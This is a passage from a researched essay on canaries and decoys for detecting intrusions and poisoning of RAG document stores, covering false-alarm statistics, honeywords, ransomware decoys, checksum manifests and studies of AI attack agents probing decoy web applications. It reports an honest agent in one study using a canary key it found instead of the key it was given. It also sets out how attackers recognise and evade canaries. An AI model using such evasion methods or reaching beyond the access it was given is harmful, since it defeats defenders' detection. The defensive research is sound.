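Suppose a team checks its canaries once a day, one day in 1,000 contains an attack, and the canaries catch 64 percent of attacks, which is the share of successful attackers who set off a trap in the web-shop contest. Over 100,000 days there are 100 attacks, and the canaries catch 64 of them. With a false positive rate of 1 percent, the other 99,900 days produce 999 false alarms, so only about 6 percent of the 1,063 alarms are real. With a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, there are about ten false alarms, and about 86 percent of alarms are real.

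The table shows the share of alarms that are real for a canary that catches 64 percent of attacks.

| False positive rate | One attack per 100 days | One per 1,000 days | One per 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 87% | 39% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 86% | 39% |

When attacks are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are real far more than catching more attacks does. At one attack per 1,000 days and a 1 percent false positive rate, even a canary that caught every attack would raise that share only from 6 to 9 percent. Allure Security Technology, which licensed the Columbia patents, reported in slides that a system researchers had built from decoys and behaviour monitoring detected 68 percent of masqueraders at a 1 percent false positive rate and 73 percent at 2 percent. If one case in 1,000 were an attack, the more sensitive setting would cut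 the share of real alarms from about 6 to 3.5 percent.

A canary can be worth having even if only 6 percent of its alarms are real. The team would check about 17 alarms for each real attack, which would take less than three hours at ten minutes each. But staff who have dismissed the last fifty alarms may dismiss the next one without looking, and an attacker can set off false alarms to encourage this.

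A false alarm percentage also needs a unit. Ben Salem built a separate detector that learned how a computer's owner normally searches for files, and it wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of the two-minute windows of the owner's activity. An eight-hour day has 240 of these windows, so constant use would produce two or three false alarms a day. Requiring decoy evidence as well lowered the rate to 0.77 percent.

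Voris, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Active authentication using file system decoys and user behavior modeling*, measured false alarms by hours of use, which is a clearer unit. In a study with 160 people, their combination of decoys and behaviour monitoring had a 95 percent chance of detecting an intruder within 15 minutes, with at most one false alarm per 40 hours of use. That is about one per employee per working week, so a company with 1,000 employees could get up to 1,000 false alarms a week.

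### What a record without false alarms proves

If n independent cases produce no false alarms, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence range for the true false positive rate is about 3/n. This quick estimate, called the rule of three, applies to cases like the 258 employees in the web-trap trial, who set off no false alarms.

The rule comes from finding the false-alarm rate f above which a clean record would be implausible. The chance of no false alarms in n cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for f gives approximately −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. For 258 employees, that is about 1.2 percent.

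The 1.2 percent limit is per employee over the whole trial, so it doesn't belong in the daily calculation above. If each employee had used the system on 100 days, counting employee-days would give 25,800 cases and lower the limit to about 0.01 percent. But the rule assumes that cases are independent, and 100 days of one person following the same routine are not independent. The most cautious reading is that the trial had 258 cases. All of them came from one company, so even the 1.2 percent limit may not apply elsewhere.

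The same reasoning applies to a perfect detection record. Ben Salem's decoys caught all 40 simulated intruders. If they missed one intruder in ten on average, the chance of catching all 40 would be 0.9⁴⁰, or 1.5 percent. A true miss rate of 10 percent is therefore unlikely, but 5 percent is quite compatible with the result.

To show that its false positive rate is below 0.01 percent, a team needs about 30,000 independent cases without a false alarm. At one case per day, that would take 82 years, so no single organisation can show that it belongs in the bottom row of the table by checking its canaries daily.

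### Testing canaries with planted corruption

Methods for testing decoys are still immature. In *Beyond Guesswork*, Kahlhofer and Krieger (2026) call the basic methods for measuring deception underdeveloped, even as generative AI makes convincing traps easier to produce. Ben Salem and Stolfo had already complained in *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies* that studies of this kind lacked rigour.

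Some methods have narrower uses. *Honeyquest* (Kahlhofer, Achleitner and colleagues, 2024) shows people descriptions of systems and asks them to mark what they would attack and where they suspect a trap. This is a fast way to discard unconvincing decoys before building them, but it can't provide a detection rate because participants don't carry out any attacks.

*Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes measuring the use of resources instead of detection. Its "deception exchange rate" divides the resources attackers waste, weighted by how much each attacker matters, by everything the defender spends, including staff time and added risk. This is a sensible measure for decoys that keep intruders busy, but it is much less useful for canaries meant to reveal poisoning. An attacker who adds a false document and leaves wastes nothing on the canaries, and a canary that catches an attack at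 once may also waste very little of the attacker's time.

A seeded trial measures detection directly. The tester makes harmless changes to the knowledge source without telling the people who monitor the canaries, then counts how many of the changes they catch. Bowen's doctoral thesis is a partial precedent, as it used decoys to measure security in experiments with about 4,000 university students and staff.

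For a company's document collection, the tester might make 50 changes at random times over a year. These could include adding a false page about canteen hours, editing a form number or deleting a notice about bicycle parking. The tester logs every change in order to undo it later. Management has to approve the trial, but the monitoring staff shouldn't know when changes will come. The tester shouldn't know where the canaries are, because that could affect which pages the tester chooses and make the canaries look better or worse than they are.

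Someone independent should also do the scoring. In *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), the researchers admit that they graded a system they had built, and that publishing their criteria did not remove the incentive to be generous. A team can avoid much of this bias by writing down in advance what counts as a catch, for instance that someone must identify the altered page within a week.

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the canary. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), which tests a system that diverts AI attackers to an isolated copy of their target, distinguishes attackers that the system diverted from those that never had a working exploit. A seeded trial needs a similar distinction. If the retriever never returns the false page about canteen hours, the page does no harm, but this should not count as a success for the canary.

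The tester should report each kind of corruption separately, because a combined score can hide a kind that the canaries miss. Suppose they catch 32 of the 50 changes, or 64 percent, with a 95 percent confidence range of roughly 50 to 76 percent. They could get that score by catching 32 of 35 edits and none of 15 added documents.

Measuring the false alarm rate requires a period with no planted changes. The *Gingerbread House* experiments include a small version of this. A harmless crawler visits after every run with deception, and the researchers record how the system classifies it. A company should use a longer period that covers its normal events, such as index rebuilds, backups, virus scans and new employees asking odd questions. Staff should still investigate every alarm, because a real attack could happen during the trial. If 300 days pass without a false alarm, the true daily rate could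 still be as high as 1 percent.

A company with a RAG system can measure some false alarms faster by replaying 30,000 old questions through the retriever and counting how often a canary comes up. Many of the questions will be similar, so they provide less evidence than 30,000 independent ones would. Even a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent per question would produce one every five days on average at 2,000 questions a day. Replaying questions also doesn't test for alarms caused by backups or virus scans, so the company still needs the quiet period.

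Results from someone else's system are a poor substitute for testing one's own. *Perry* (2025), a tool for running deception experiments on simulated networks, compared two ways of arranging decoys. In a network modelled on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, one arrangement delayed an attacker 18 percent longer than the other. In a network modelled on the credit agency Equifax, the two arrangements did equally well. An attacker who already knew the network avoided the decoys.

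The team can't take the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are correct, straight from the trial, because planted attacks are far more common than real ones. With 32 catches in the seeded part and three false alarms in 300 quiet days, 91 percent of the alarms would be correct. If only one day in 1,000 contained an attack, about 6 percent of the same canaries' alarms would be correct. The team should use the catch rate and false positive rate from the trial to calculate this share for several plausible attack rates.

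## How attackers recognise and avoid canaries

The catch rate a company measures in a seeded trial holds only while attackers can't tell its canaries from real items. The red team that had read the decoy product's manual avoided the alarm without knowing which machines were fake. An attacker who can identify the canaries can avoid them even more easily. The most precise research on this problem concerns passwords, where each decoy is a short piece of text and a thief either picks the real one or doesn't.

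### Decoys in a password file

A website normally stores a hash of each password, a scrambled version that software can check a login against but can't directly unscramble. A thief who steals the hashes can still hash billions of likely passwords and look for matches. Some administrators therefore add fake accounts and watch for logins to them, but a thief may be able to tell from the usernames which accounts are fake.

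Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, proposed hiding decoys inside the real accounts instead. For each account, the site stores a list of hashes of the real password and n decoys, called honeywords. A separate, well-protected server, the honeychecker, stores only the real password's position in each list. When someone enters a password on the list, the site sends its position to the honeychecker, which raises an alarm if the position is wrong. The user doesn't know the honeywords, so she is unlikely to type one. An intruder who breaks into only the honeychecker gets a table of positions, which he can't use to log in.

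Juels and Rivest define indistinguishability as a game. The thief sees all n + 1 passwords for an account and either passes or picks one. The scheme's flatness, ε, is the best chance any thief who picks can have of choosing the real password. It can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), because a thief can always pick at random. A scheme that reaches this limit is perfectly flat. Juels and Rivest recommend 20 passwords per account, or n = 19. With a perfectly flat scheme, a thief who picks then has a 5 percent chance of getting in and a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm.

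They also argue that a much worse scheme could be good enough, because a thief with a whole password file usually wants many accounts. If each login independently has a 25 percent chance of triggering an alarm, ten logins trigger at least one with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent. This assumes that the thief can't tell which accounts are safe.

### Avoiding the alarm or causing a false one

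Flatness accounts only for a thief who wants to avoid the alarm. Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2024), in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, add a second attacker, who has stolen nothing and wants to trigger a false alarm. Let p be the real password, H the set of honeywords, and α the number of different honeywords that someone must enter to raise the alarm (usually one).

- The thief knows every password in the account's list, as well as the user's passwords at other sites. He submits a set of guesses G and wins if G contains p and fewer than α honeywords.
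- The false-alarm attacker knows p and the method the site uses to generate honeywords, but not H. He may have phished the password, or he may be the user himself. He submits up to β guesses and wins if they include at least α honeywords.

The scheme's false negative rate is the best thief's chance of winning, and its false positive rate is the best false-alarm attacker's chance. Ideally, the false negative rate would be α/(n + 1) and the false positive rate would be close to zero.

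The two goals conflict. Suppose Anna's password is "heron-lake7" at one site and "heron-lake8" at another. If the second site's honeywords are unrelated passwords such as "sunshine44", a thief who knows her first password will spot the real one. If the honeywords include "heron-lake3" and "heron-lake9", he has to guess. But then anyone who knows "heron-lake8" can set off the alarm by trying other final digits, and Anna could set it off herself by hitting the wrong key. Das and Kundu (2025), in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, warn that typing errors and auto-correct can trigger decoys that are too close to the real password.

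Huang and colleagues measured this conflict with leaked passwords from 196 million users, almost half of whom reused passwords. They tested more than twenty ways to generate honeywords and allowed the false-alarm attacker 1,000 guesses.

| | 19 honeywords | 99 honeywords |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal miss rate | 5% | 1% |
| Lowest miss rate of any scheme | 54% | 47% |
| False-alarm rate when one honeyword is enough | above 27% for every scheme | above 34% for every scheme |
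| Miss rate of schemes with almost no false alarms | above 81% | above 72% |

The scheme with the 54 percent miss rate makes honeywords by altering the real password in ways that people tend to alter their own. These honeywords are the hardest to tell from the real password, but the false-alarm attacker guessed one of them about 89 percent of the time. Requiring more honeywords to be entered before the alarm goes off reduces false alarms but gives the thief more tries. Allowing only 1,000 guesses favours the defender, since Huang and colleagues cite advice that an account should withstand a million.

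These averages also hide how often the schemes fail on the accounts a thief would attack first. For at least 43 percent of accounts, one of the passwords in the list exactly matched the user's password at another site. When thieves targeted these accounts, even the three best schemes failed to detect them at least 93 percent of the time, and the others missed nearly all of them. A thief with a 54 percent chance of escaping each time would get through ten logins unnoticed only 0.2 percent of the time, but one who chose these accounts and had a 93 percent chance would do so almost half the time.

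### A trained classifier and a random defence

A thief can also pick out the real password without knowing the user's other passwords. In *When AI Defeats Password Deception!*, Dani, McCulloh and Saxena (2024) trained a neural network to tell real passwords from honeywords, then used it to rank the 20 passwords in each account. They tested honeywords generated in three ways: replacing characters at random, using a language-processing model to find existing passwords similar to the real one, and combining the two techniques.

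The table shows how often the network's first choice was the real password. A random choice would be right 5 percent of the time.

| Source of the training data | Random replacement | Similar passwords | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier breach of the same site | 52.8% | 14.8% | 51.6% |
| A breach of another site | 51.8% | 8.2% | 48.1% |
| Passwords the attacker generated himself | 47.9% | 6.1% | 36.9% |

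The bottom row worries me-too defenders most, or should, because that attacker needed no stolen answers.

When a site uses a published technique, attackers can use it too. One attacker generated realistic passwords, ran the technique on them to produce honeywords, and trained a network on the results. The similar-password technique held up well against this attacker, at 6.1 percent, but it might do worse against one who also knew the user's other passwords.

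Wang and Reiter had already proposed a scheme that doesn't try to imitate the user at all. In *Bernoulli Honeywords* (Wang and Reiter, 2022), every possible password except the real one becomes a honeyword with the same small probability q, independently of the others. The site can't list so many honeywords, so it uses a compact data structure that accepts a random share of all possible passwords. Someone who makes ℓ guesses without having stolen the file then causes a false alarm with probability

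1 − (1 − q)^ℓ.

If q is one in 100,000, then 1,000 guesses give the attacker about a 1 percent chance of hitting a honeyword. Knowing about the user doesn't change this chance, because the honeywords are unrelated to her.

The thief's best strategy is to rank all possible passwords by how likely the user is to have chosen them, then try the first one the site would accept. If the real password is in position r, the probability that at least one honeyword comes before it is 1 − (1 − q)^(r − 1), or about 63 percent for position 100,000. The defender can calculate the scheme's false alarm rate, but the scheme doesn't protect reused passwords, because a thief who knows the password from another site where the user has reused it can put it in position 1, ahead of every honeyword.

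Wang and Reiter consider the false alarm rate the more important of the two. A breach alarm forces a site to reset every password and start an investigation, and they cite an IBM estimate that detecting and escalating a breach costs $1.24 million on average. They also describe a study in which researchers used decoy accounts to find 18 apparent breaches and told the sites' administrators. Only a third of the sites replied, one said it would force a password reset, and none told their users. According to Das and Kundu, the major login platforms had still not adopted honeywords by 2025.

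### Recognising a canary by its origin

Attackers can recognise a canary by where it came from, even if it looks real. The security company Thinkst offers free canary keys for Amazon's cloud. The keys work but give access to nothing, and using one alerts whoever planted it. TruffleHog scans for leaked credentials and tests whether they work. Companies use it to clean up their own systems, and intruders use it to sort through what they have stolen. Testing a canary key with TruffleHog used to trigger the alert.

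*TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off* (Ayrey, February 2024) announced that the scanner could recognise Thinkst's free canary keys without using them. The keys shared traces of a common origin, which the scanner could read from the key itself without contacting Amazon. Making the keys more realistic would not have fixed this, because they were already genuine.

Ayrey acknowledged that the feature would help attackers avoid traps. But it also let defenders scan their own systems without setting off false alarms, and he was confident that attackers would have worked out the method anyway. The feature didn't cover Thinkst's paid canaries or those that companies host themselves.

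That exception mattered 14 months later in the Grafana Labs breach, where the intruder used TruffleHog to test stolen keys. Grafana Labs had tried Thinkst's free canaries and then moved to the paid service, partly because its keys were harder to detect. TruffleHog would have recognised a free key and not tested it. The company had also put different keys in different code repositories, so the alert showed where the intruder had got in. He later deleted his copy of the code and the records of his workflow runs, but by then the security team was investigating.

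The incident shows that intruders run tools that can recognise canaries, and that a canary missing from the tool's list can still catch them. This may stop working if someone compiles a similar list for the paid keys. Grafana Labs recommends using each key in only one place, replacing any key that has been triggered, and giving keys ordinary names without the word "canary".

The company also had a version of the honeyword problem with its own staff. Before it announced the canaries, several employees set them off while looking around. Announcing canaries reduces false alarms, but it makes insiders harder to catch and may tip off an attacker.

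### An early attempt to trap attacks on AI

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) tried a similar idea on image classifiers in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels slightly, using a search algorithm to find the right changes. The researchers trained deliberate weaknesses, or trapdoors, into the classifier that were easier for the algorithm to find than natural ones. An image that exploited a trapdoor produced a recognisable pattern of activity inside the network, which a detector looked for.

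The defence assumed that the attacker had the classifier but not the detector. It caught standard attacks with high accuracy, though Shan and colleagues reported before publication that attacks an outside collaborator had tailored to the trapdoors weakened it. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) reduced the detection rate of the basic version to zero in two and a half hours, even with the detector set to reject 10 percent of harmless images. The defence also failed when the attacker didn't know the pattern the detector looked for.

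Shan and colleagues then added more randomness to the published version. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) also defeated that version in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. Their attack succeeded 100 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent in the original evaluation, and the defence's inventors confirmed the result. The first tests had mostly used attacks designed without trapdoors in mind, and such tests are weak evidence of how a defence performs against an attacker who knows about it.

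### Decoys written by software

Writing convincing decoys by hand is slow, but language models can help. Reti, Becker and colleagues used them to produce seven kinds of decoy, including invoices, log files and databases, in *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024). They compared 210 prompts but measured the quality of only two kinds of decoy, one of which was honeywords (decoy passwords). An existing attack tool picked the real password from among GPT-3.5's honeywords 15 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for honeywords made with Juels and Rivest's methods.

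Dani and colleagues' neural network had almost the same success rate against GPT-3.5 honeywords, with a correct first guess 14 to 15 percent of the time. Neither attack used the victim's other passwords. When Huang and colleagues tested a method based on the older GPT-3 against an attacker who had those passwords, the attacker avoided the alarm 58 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but what the attacker knows about the user seems to matter more than how natural the decoys look.

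*PHANTOM* tailors fake credentials to a particular organisation by using its domain, services and naming habits. A generic decoy might instead name its owner "admin". Scanners flagged 13 percent of the tailored credentials and 39 percent of the generic ones.

These figures are weak evidence that the credentials would fool an attacker. The scanners were simulations, and one of them looked for references to the organisation, which the generator adds. The paper's 100 percent "human acceptance" is also a computed score that involved no human judges. Each method produced only 32 credentials. It makes sense that decoys need local detail, but a fair test would use real scanners and people who know the company.

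### When the attacker is an AI agent

Several 2026 studies tested AI agents against decoys, and they suggest that placement matters at least as much as appearance. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) let a small language model attack a mock database that leaked a real key through a debugging page. The decoys nearby included a backup file containing a canary key. In both runs with decoys, each using a different arrangement, the model took the leaked key and exported the records in six requests without touching a decoy.

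Ghifiardi then removed the leak and put a canary key on the debugging page instead. An even smaller model used the canary in 19 of 20 sessions, and the system cut the model off each time. With so few sessions, the true rate of use could be anywhere from about 76 to 99 percent. The instructions also told the model where to look, so the experiment shows what happens once an attacker reaches the canary, but not how often an attacker would find it.

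The canary identified the attacker but protected no more records than closing the leak did on its own. In another 20 sessions, Ghifiardi closed the leak without planting a canary, and the model again exported nothing.

A canary can also flag an honest agent. In a separate run, Ghifiardi gave an honest AI agent the correct key in its instructions. The agent still visited the debugging page, used the canary key it found there instead, and lost its access. A human employee with a working key would have little reason to do that. This happened only once, with a small model, but it undermines the assumption that only intruders use canaries.

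Stronger agents are warier of planted secrets. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* tested two attackers on web applications containing such secrets, after telling both to distrust conveniently placed shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies have used, ran on a DeepSeek model and reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. The two attackers had different instructions and different ways of reporting results, so the difference in models may not explain the whole gap.

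ARTEX sometimes spotted a decoy by checking whether it behaved consistently. In one run, it noticed that a page returned the same secret for every request, even those that should have failed. But recognising one decoy didn't always make ARTEX suspicious of others. In five runs, it called one item a decoy but reported another planted secret as genuine. In one of these runs, the secret it reported came from the same file as a password it had already rejected as fake.

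An attacker that avoids the decoys can still be detected. The system in these experiments also monitored for attack attempts on parts of the application it had flagged as vulnerable, and these attempts exposed ARTEX more often than the decoys did. Against Opus 4.8, which submitted no planted secrets, the defence still reduced the number of applications successfully attacked from 26 of 40 to 5.

In *Honeyval*, Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026) measured recognition more directly. They had language models imitate 16 web applications and sent AI agents to attack them. The agents could report a honeypot and leave, but in most set-ups they recognised the imitation well under 40 percent of the time. The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to these imitations, compared with 30.7 to simpler, rule-based ones. They also attacked real applications as a control, which is important because an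 agent that called everything a honeypot would recognise every imitation but never break into anything.

These rates could change quickly, because an attacker can easily adjust an agent's instructions. *Rouxii* (2026) found that prompting can make agents good at spotting honeypots, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that some attack agents skip machines they suspect. The human professionals in the Tularosa study rarely identified decoys even after a warning, but defenders shouldn't count on AI attackers having the same difficulty.

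### Comparing canary documents with real ones

An attacker who can read a company's whole document collection has far more to compare than a password thief, who sees 20 short strings per account. He might notice that no other page links to certain documents, that someone created them all on the same afternoon, or that nobody has edited them since. A decoy on executive hotel allowances might contradict the expense forms. Each clue is weak, but a classifier can combine them.

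A classifier can help an attacker avoid canaries even if most of the documents it flags are real. Suppose a collection of a million documents contains 1,000 canaries, and the classifier flags 90 percent of the canaries and 1 percent of the real documents. Only about 8 percent of the 10,890 flagged documents are canaries, but the attacker can skip them all and lose just 1 percent of the real documents. Among the documents that remain, the share of canaries falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,900. If the attacker then opens 100 of them at random, the chance of hitting a canary is about 1 percent, compared with 9.5 percent without the classifier.

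A document thief has an easier task than a password thief, who has to pick the one real password from among decoys called honeywords. The document thief can mistake thousands of real documents for canaries and still get most of what he came for. If he needs one particular contract, though, he has to judge correctly whether it is real, and his odds look more like the password thief's.

An attacker has to read the documents before he can compare them, and in an ordinary archive reading them would set off any access canaries. In a RAG system he can avoid this by taking over the indexer's account, which the alarms have to ignore. An attacker who can only question the chatbot sees a few passages at a time, so he would need many questions to learn as much.

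Research on passwords suggests how to make canary documents harder to pick out. Huang and colleagues found that when a password manager creates a user's passwords, only honeywords (decoy passwords) from the same generator are convincing. A thief who has seen more of the user's passwords than the site has may also be better at working out the generator's settings. By the same logic, decoy documents should come from the same process as the real ones, with the same templates, authors and editing history. If staff draft their reports with a language model, the decoys should come from that model too. If a company has a different model write 1,000 decoys in one batch, an attacker could identify them more easily by generating similar documents and training a classifier on them.

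Change canaries avoid this problem because they don't have to be fake. A company can record the exact contents of 1,000 real documents and check later whether anyone has altered them. No classifier can pick these out by their content, since they are ordinary documents. The company only has to hide which documents it checks, and it can keep that list on a separate server, much as the honeychecker stores the positions of the real passwords.

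## Detecting changes by checking planted items

How much we can infer about a collection of 1,000,000 documents from checking 1,000 of them each night is a sampling problem. In 2007, cryptographers solved a related problem, in which a customer stores a large file with an online archive she doesn't fully trust.

### Sentinels and spot checks

A customer wants to check that an archive still holds her file intact, without downloading it. She could compute a hash of the file with a secret key before uploading it, then later send the archive the key and ask for the hash. A matching hash would be strong proof, but the archive would have to read the whole file for every check, and she would need a new key and stored hash each time.

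In *PORs*, Juels and Kaliski (2007) proposed planting check values, called sentinels, in the file instead. The customer's software prepares the file in four steps.

1. It adds error-correcting data, which allow it to rebuild the original if a small part is lost or damaged.
2. It encrypts the result, so that every block looks random.
3. It adds the sentinels, which are random-looking blocks derived from a secret key. They typically make up about 2 percent of the stored file.
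4. It shuffles all the blocks into an order that only someone with the key can work out.

To check the file, the customer names the positions of some sentinels and the archive sends back the blocks stored there. The archive can't tell sentinels from data, so if it has damaged 20 percent of the blocks, each sentinel has about a one in five chance of exposing the damage, and checking a few hundred makes detection almost certain. Each sentinel works only once, because asking for it reveals its position.

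In the same year, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, found a way to do this without planting anything. The customer computes a short tag for every real block with her secret key, and can then demand proof for a random selection of blocks as often as she likes. A longer version of the work, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, gives the mathematics. If a share f of the blocks is damaged, a random check misses the damage with probability 1 − f. The chance that at least one of c checks finds it is therefore about

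1 − (1 − f)^c.

If 1 percent of the blocks are damaged, 300 checks detect the damage 95 percent of the time, and 460 checks detect it 99 percent of the time. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the file, so the method suits very large archives.

The same formula works when the number of canaries is fixed and the number of edits varies. In a collection of a million passages with 1,000 canaries, each random edit has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a canary.

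| What the attacker does | Chance of disturbing at least one canary |
|---|---|
| Alters 5 passages at random | 0.5% |
| Alters 100 at random | 10% |
| Alters 1,000 at random | 63% |
| Alters 3,000 at random | 95% |
| Adds 5 passages and alters none | 0% |

So 1,000 canaries are good at detecting damage to 0.3 percent or more of the collection but very poor at detecting five edits. Planting more of them improves detection slowly. To catch five random edits 95 percent of the time, the company would have to watch about 450,000 of its million passages.

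Ateniese and colleagues say that spot checks alone are not enough when only a few blocks change. Like Juels and Kaliski, they solve this with the error-correcting data. An attack on the file succeeds only if it does lasting damage and goes unnoticed. If the archive flips three bits, the checks will probably miss the change, but the customer's software repairs it. Damage to a fifth of the file is too extensive to repair, but the checks detect it.

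A document collection can be sampled for changes, but it has no built-in way to repair them. If someone changes the hotel limit from 140 to 410 euros, the correct figure can't be recovered from the other 999,999 passages. A poisoner may also need to change only one number, whereas a dishonest archive has to delete a lot of data to save disk space.

### When the attacker chooses what to alter

The table's figures apply to an attacker who alters passages at random. A poisoner instead looks for a specific page, such as the one on hotel limits, and edits it.

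Suppose the company secretly draws its 1,000 watched items at random from all its real passages. Each passage then has a one in 1,000 chance of being on the list, so an attacker who edits any five still has a 0.5 percent chance of changing a watched one. That figure doesn't hold when the canaries are invented documents. An attacker has no reason to edit a fake notice about bicycle parking, for example, so his chance of disturbing a canary may be close to zero.

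The company can do better than chance by guessing which passages an attacker would want to change. If 600 passages contain bank details, spending limits or safety instructions, it can check all 600 and spread the other 400 checks over the rest. Any edit to those 600 will then show up, but this only helps if the company guesses right.

### Ransomware decoys

The best-tested change canaries are decoy files meant to give early warning of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. Decoy files suit this task because ransomware has to alter files to do harm, and usually alters as many as it can.

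In *RTrap*, Ganfure, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a clustering algorithm to choose typical files in each folder and planted renamed copies as decoys. When a program changed a decoy, their software disconnected the computer from the network and killed the program. They tested it on a machine with 10,311 ordinary files, using 1,106 ransomware samples from 20 families. Of those samples, 846 became active.

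On average, the ransomware encrypted 18 ordinary files before it reached a decoy and another 41 before the software stopped it, about five seconds later. With two older ways of placing decoys, it encrypted 200 and 288 files before the first contact. With ten newer ransomware families, the average was 20. Ganfure and colleagues call their main result a "deception rate" of 99.82 percent, which is the share of files that survived until the first contact, not the share of attacks the decoys caught.

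Much of this success comes from planting many decoys. The computers of ten university staff who tried the system had about 15 decoys for every 510 ordinary files. If the test machine had the same proportion, ransomware that picked files at random would have encrypted about 34 before hitting a decoy, so clever placement perhaps halved the loss. At the same density, a collection of a million passages would contain nearly 30,000 canaries, yet a poisoner who altered five passages at random would trigger an alarm only about 13 percent of the time.

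Decoys also cause false alarms. Ganfure and colleagues put the rate at which the ten staff accidentally touched decoys over four weeks at 0.2 percent of the number of ordinary files. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) calculated in *CanCal* that, at that rate, a company with 1,000 computers and 100,000 files on each would get more than 196,000 alerts a month.

Wang and colleagues therefore use decoys only as a first filter. When a program changes a decoy or writes something that reads like a ransom note, their system records what the program does next, and a classifier decides whether it is ransomware. In tests with 250 real samples from the first half of 2023, the full system stopped 248. It has also run on 3.32 million computers, where it stopped 61 attacks in about a year. The number of attacks it missed there is unknown.

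Without the classifier, the false positive rate was between 76 and 90 percent in most months. This appears to be the share of alarms that were false, since most harmless programs could hardly have set off the decoys. Change canaries in a document store would raise similar false alarms whenever software converted file formats or updated a header on every page.

The good detection rates come from ransomware that mostly didn't check for decoys. In *On Deception-Based Protection Against Cryptographic Ransomware*, Genç, Lenzini and Sgandurra wrote a prototype that did check for them. It skipped files that were both hidden and filled with zeros, and this rule separated all 25 decoys of a commercial product from 30 real files. The prototype only had to read the files to apply the rule, and reading them didn't set off the alarm.

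They also built a program that watches which files the user changes and treats those as real. The better users are at leaving decoys alone, the better this works, because the decoys stand out by their lack of activity. To counter this, they propose software that edits a decoy shortly after the user edits a real file. A company could do the same with canary documents, but it would have to update the expected contents each time.

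*A Comprehensive Analysis of Machine Learning Based File Trap Selection Methods* (2024) reports that the Cerber ransomware family evaded one decoy system by checking file sizes before encrypting anything. By contrast, Ganfure and colleagues used copies of the user's own files as decoys and saw no ransomware sample that could distinguish them from real files.

Han, Lin and Porter, in *On the Effectiveness of Behavior-based Ransomware Detection*, found that the names and locations of decoys were easy to predict in practice. Ten of the 15 commercial products they tested missed a ransomware script of under 100 lines that made no attempt to hide. Not all 15 products relied on decoys, so this isn't a miss rate for decoys, but it shows how far a product can fall short of a research prototype. Genç and colleagues add that planting more decoys may not help against attackers who select their targets,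 and poisoners nearly always do.

### Checking every item instead

Sampling avoids reading everything, but reading everything takes little time when the data is text. A million passages of 1,000 characters take up about a gigabyte, which an ordinary computer can hash in seconds. Ateniese and colleagues needed heavier cryptography for remote storage, and even then checking all of a 64-megabyte file took 1.8 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for a sample.

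A company that controls its own collection can keep a manifest, which lists every item along with its checksum (a hash of its contents). Each night, software recomputes the checksums and compares them with the list. An edited item no longer matches its checksum, a deleted item is missing from the collection, and an added item isn't on the list. The manifest has to be stored where an attacker can't change it, and staff have to update it after every authorised change.

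Signatures do a similar job for stores that change constantly, such as agent memory. In *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises developers to compute a code from each sensitive memory and a secret key when the agent writes the memory, and to recompute the code when the agent reads it. A mismatch means someone has altered the memory. An intruder without the key also can't produce a valid code for a new entry. AWS notes that its memory service's audit trail doesn't detect silent changes made outside the normal process of merging memories.

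Signing each entry separately misses two kinds of change. A deleted entry leaves no bad signature to find, and an intruder can restore an old version whose signature is still valid, such as last year's hotel limit. To detect a restored old version, a system also has to check that each entry is the latest one. Stefanov, van Dijk and colleagues built this kind of check into *Iris*, a file system for companies that store data in the cloud.

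| Attack on a million passages | 1,000 randomly chosen change canaries | Manifest of every item | Signature on every entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder edits five | 0.5% chance | Found | Found |
| Intruder adds five | Missed | Found | Found |
| Intruder deletes five | 0.5% chance | Found | Missed |
| Intruder restores old versions of five | 0.5% chance at best | Found | Missed |
| Supplier submits five false documents by the normal route | Missed | Missed | Missed |

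### Whether canaries add anything

There is a strong case against using change canaries in a store the company controls. Any unauthorised edit that disturbs a canary also causes a checksum mismatch with the manifest, so checking the canary reveals no additional changes. Unlike a checksum, a canary that is an invented document can also mislead the language model.

One traditional argument for bait files is speed. Yuill, Zappe and colleagues (2004) noted in *Honeyfiles* that checksums reveal a change only at the next scheduled check, while a file server can raise an alarm as soon as someone touches a bait file. They recommended using both. But their server could set the same alarm on real files, and they suggested that an employee might switch it on for all her files when she goes home. The speed comes from monitoring the server and doesn't require planted items.

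A better argument for canaries is that they can detect changes made through stolen accounts. If an attacker logs in as an editor, his changes look authorised, and the system updates the manifest and signs the new versions. A change to a canary page would still reveal him, because no editor has any reason to change that page. This works against an attacker who replaces one bank account number with another throughout the collection, provided some canaries contain the original number, but it rarely works against one who edits a single page.

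Canaries are most useful where the company can't compare checksums before and after processing. Suppose it sends its travel rules to an outside firm that splits them into passages, has a language model condense them and hosts the search index. The passages are supposed to differ from the original pages, so their checksums will differ even if nothing has been corrupted.

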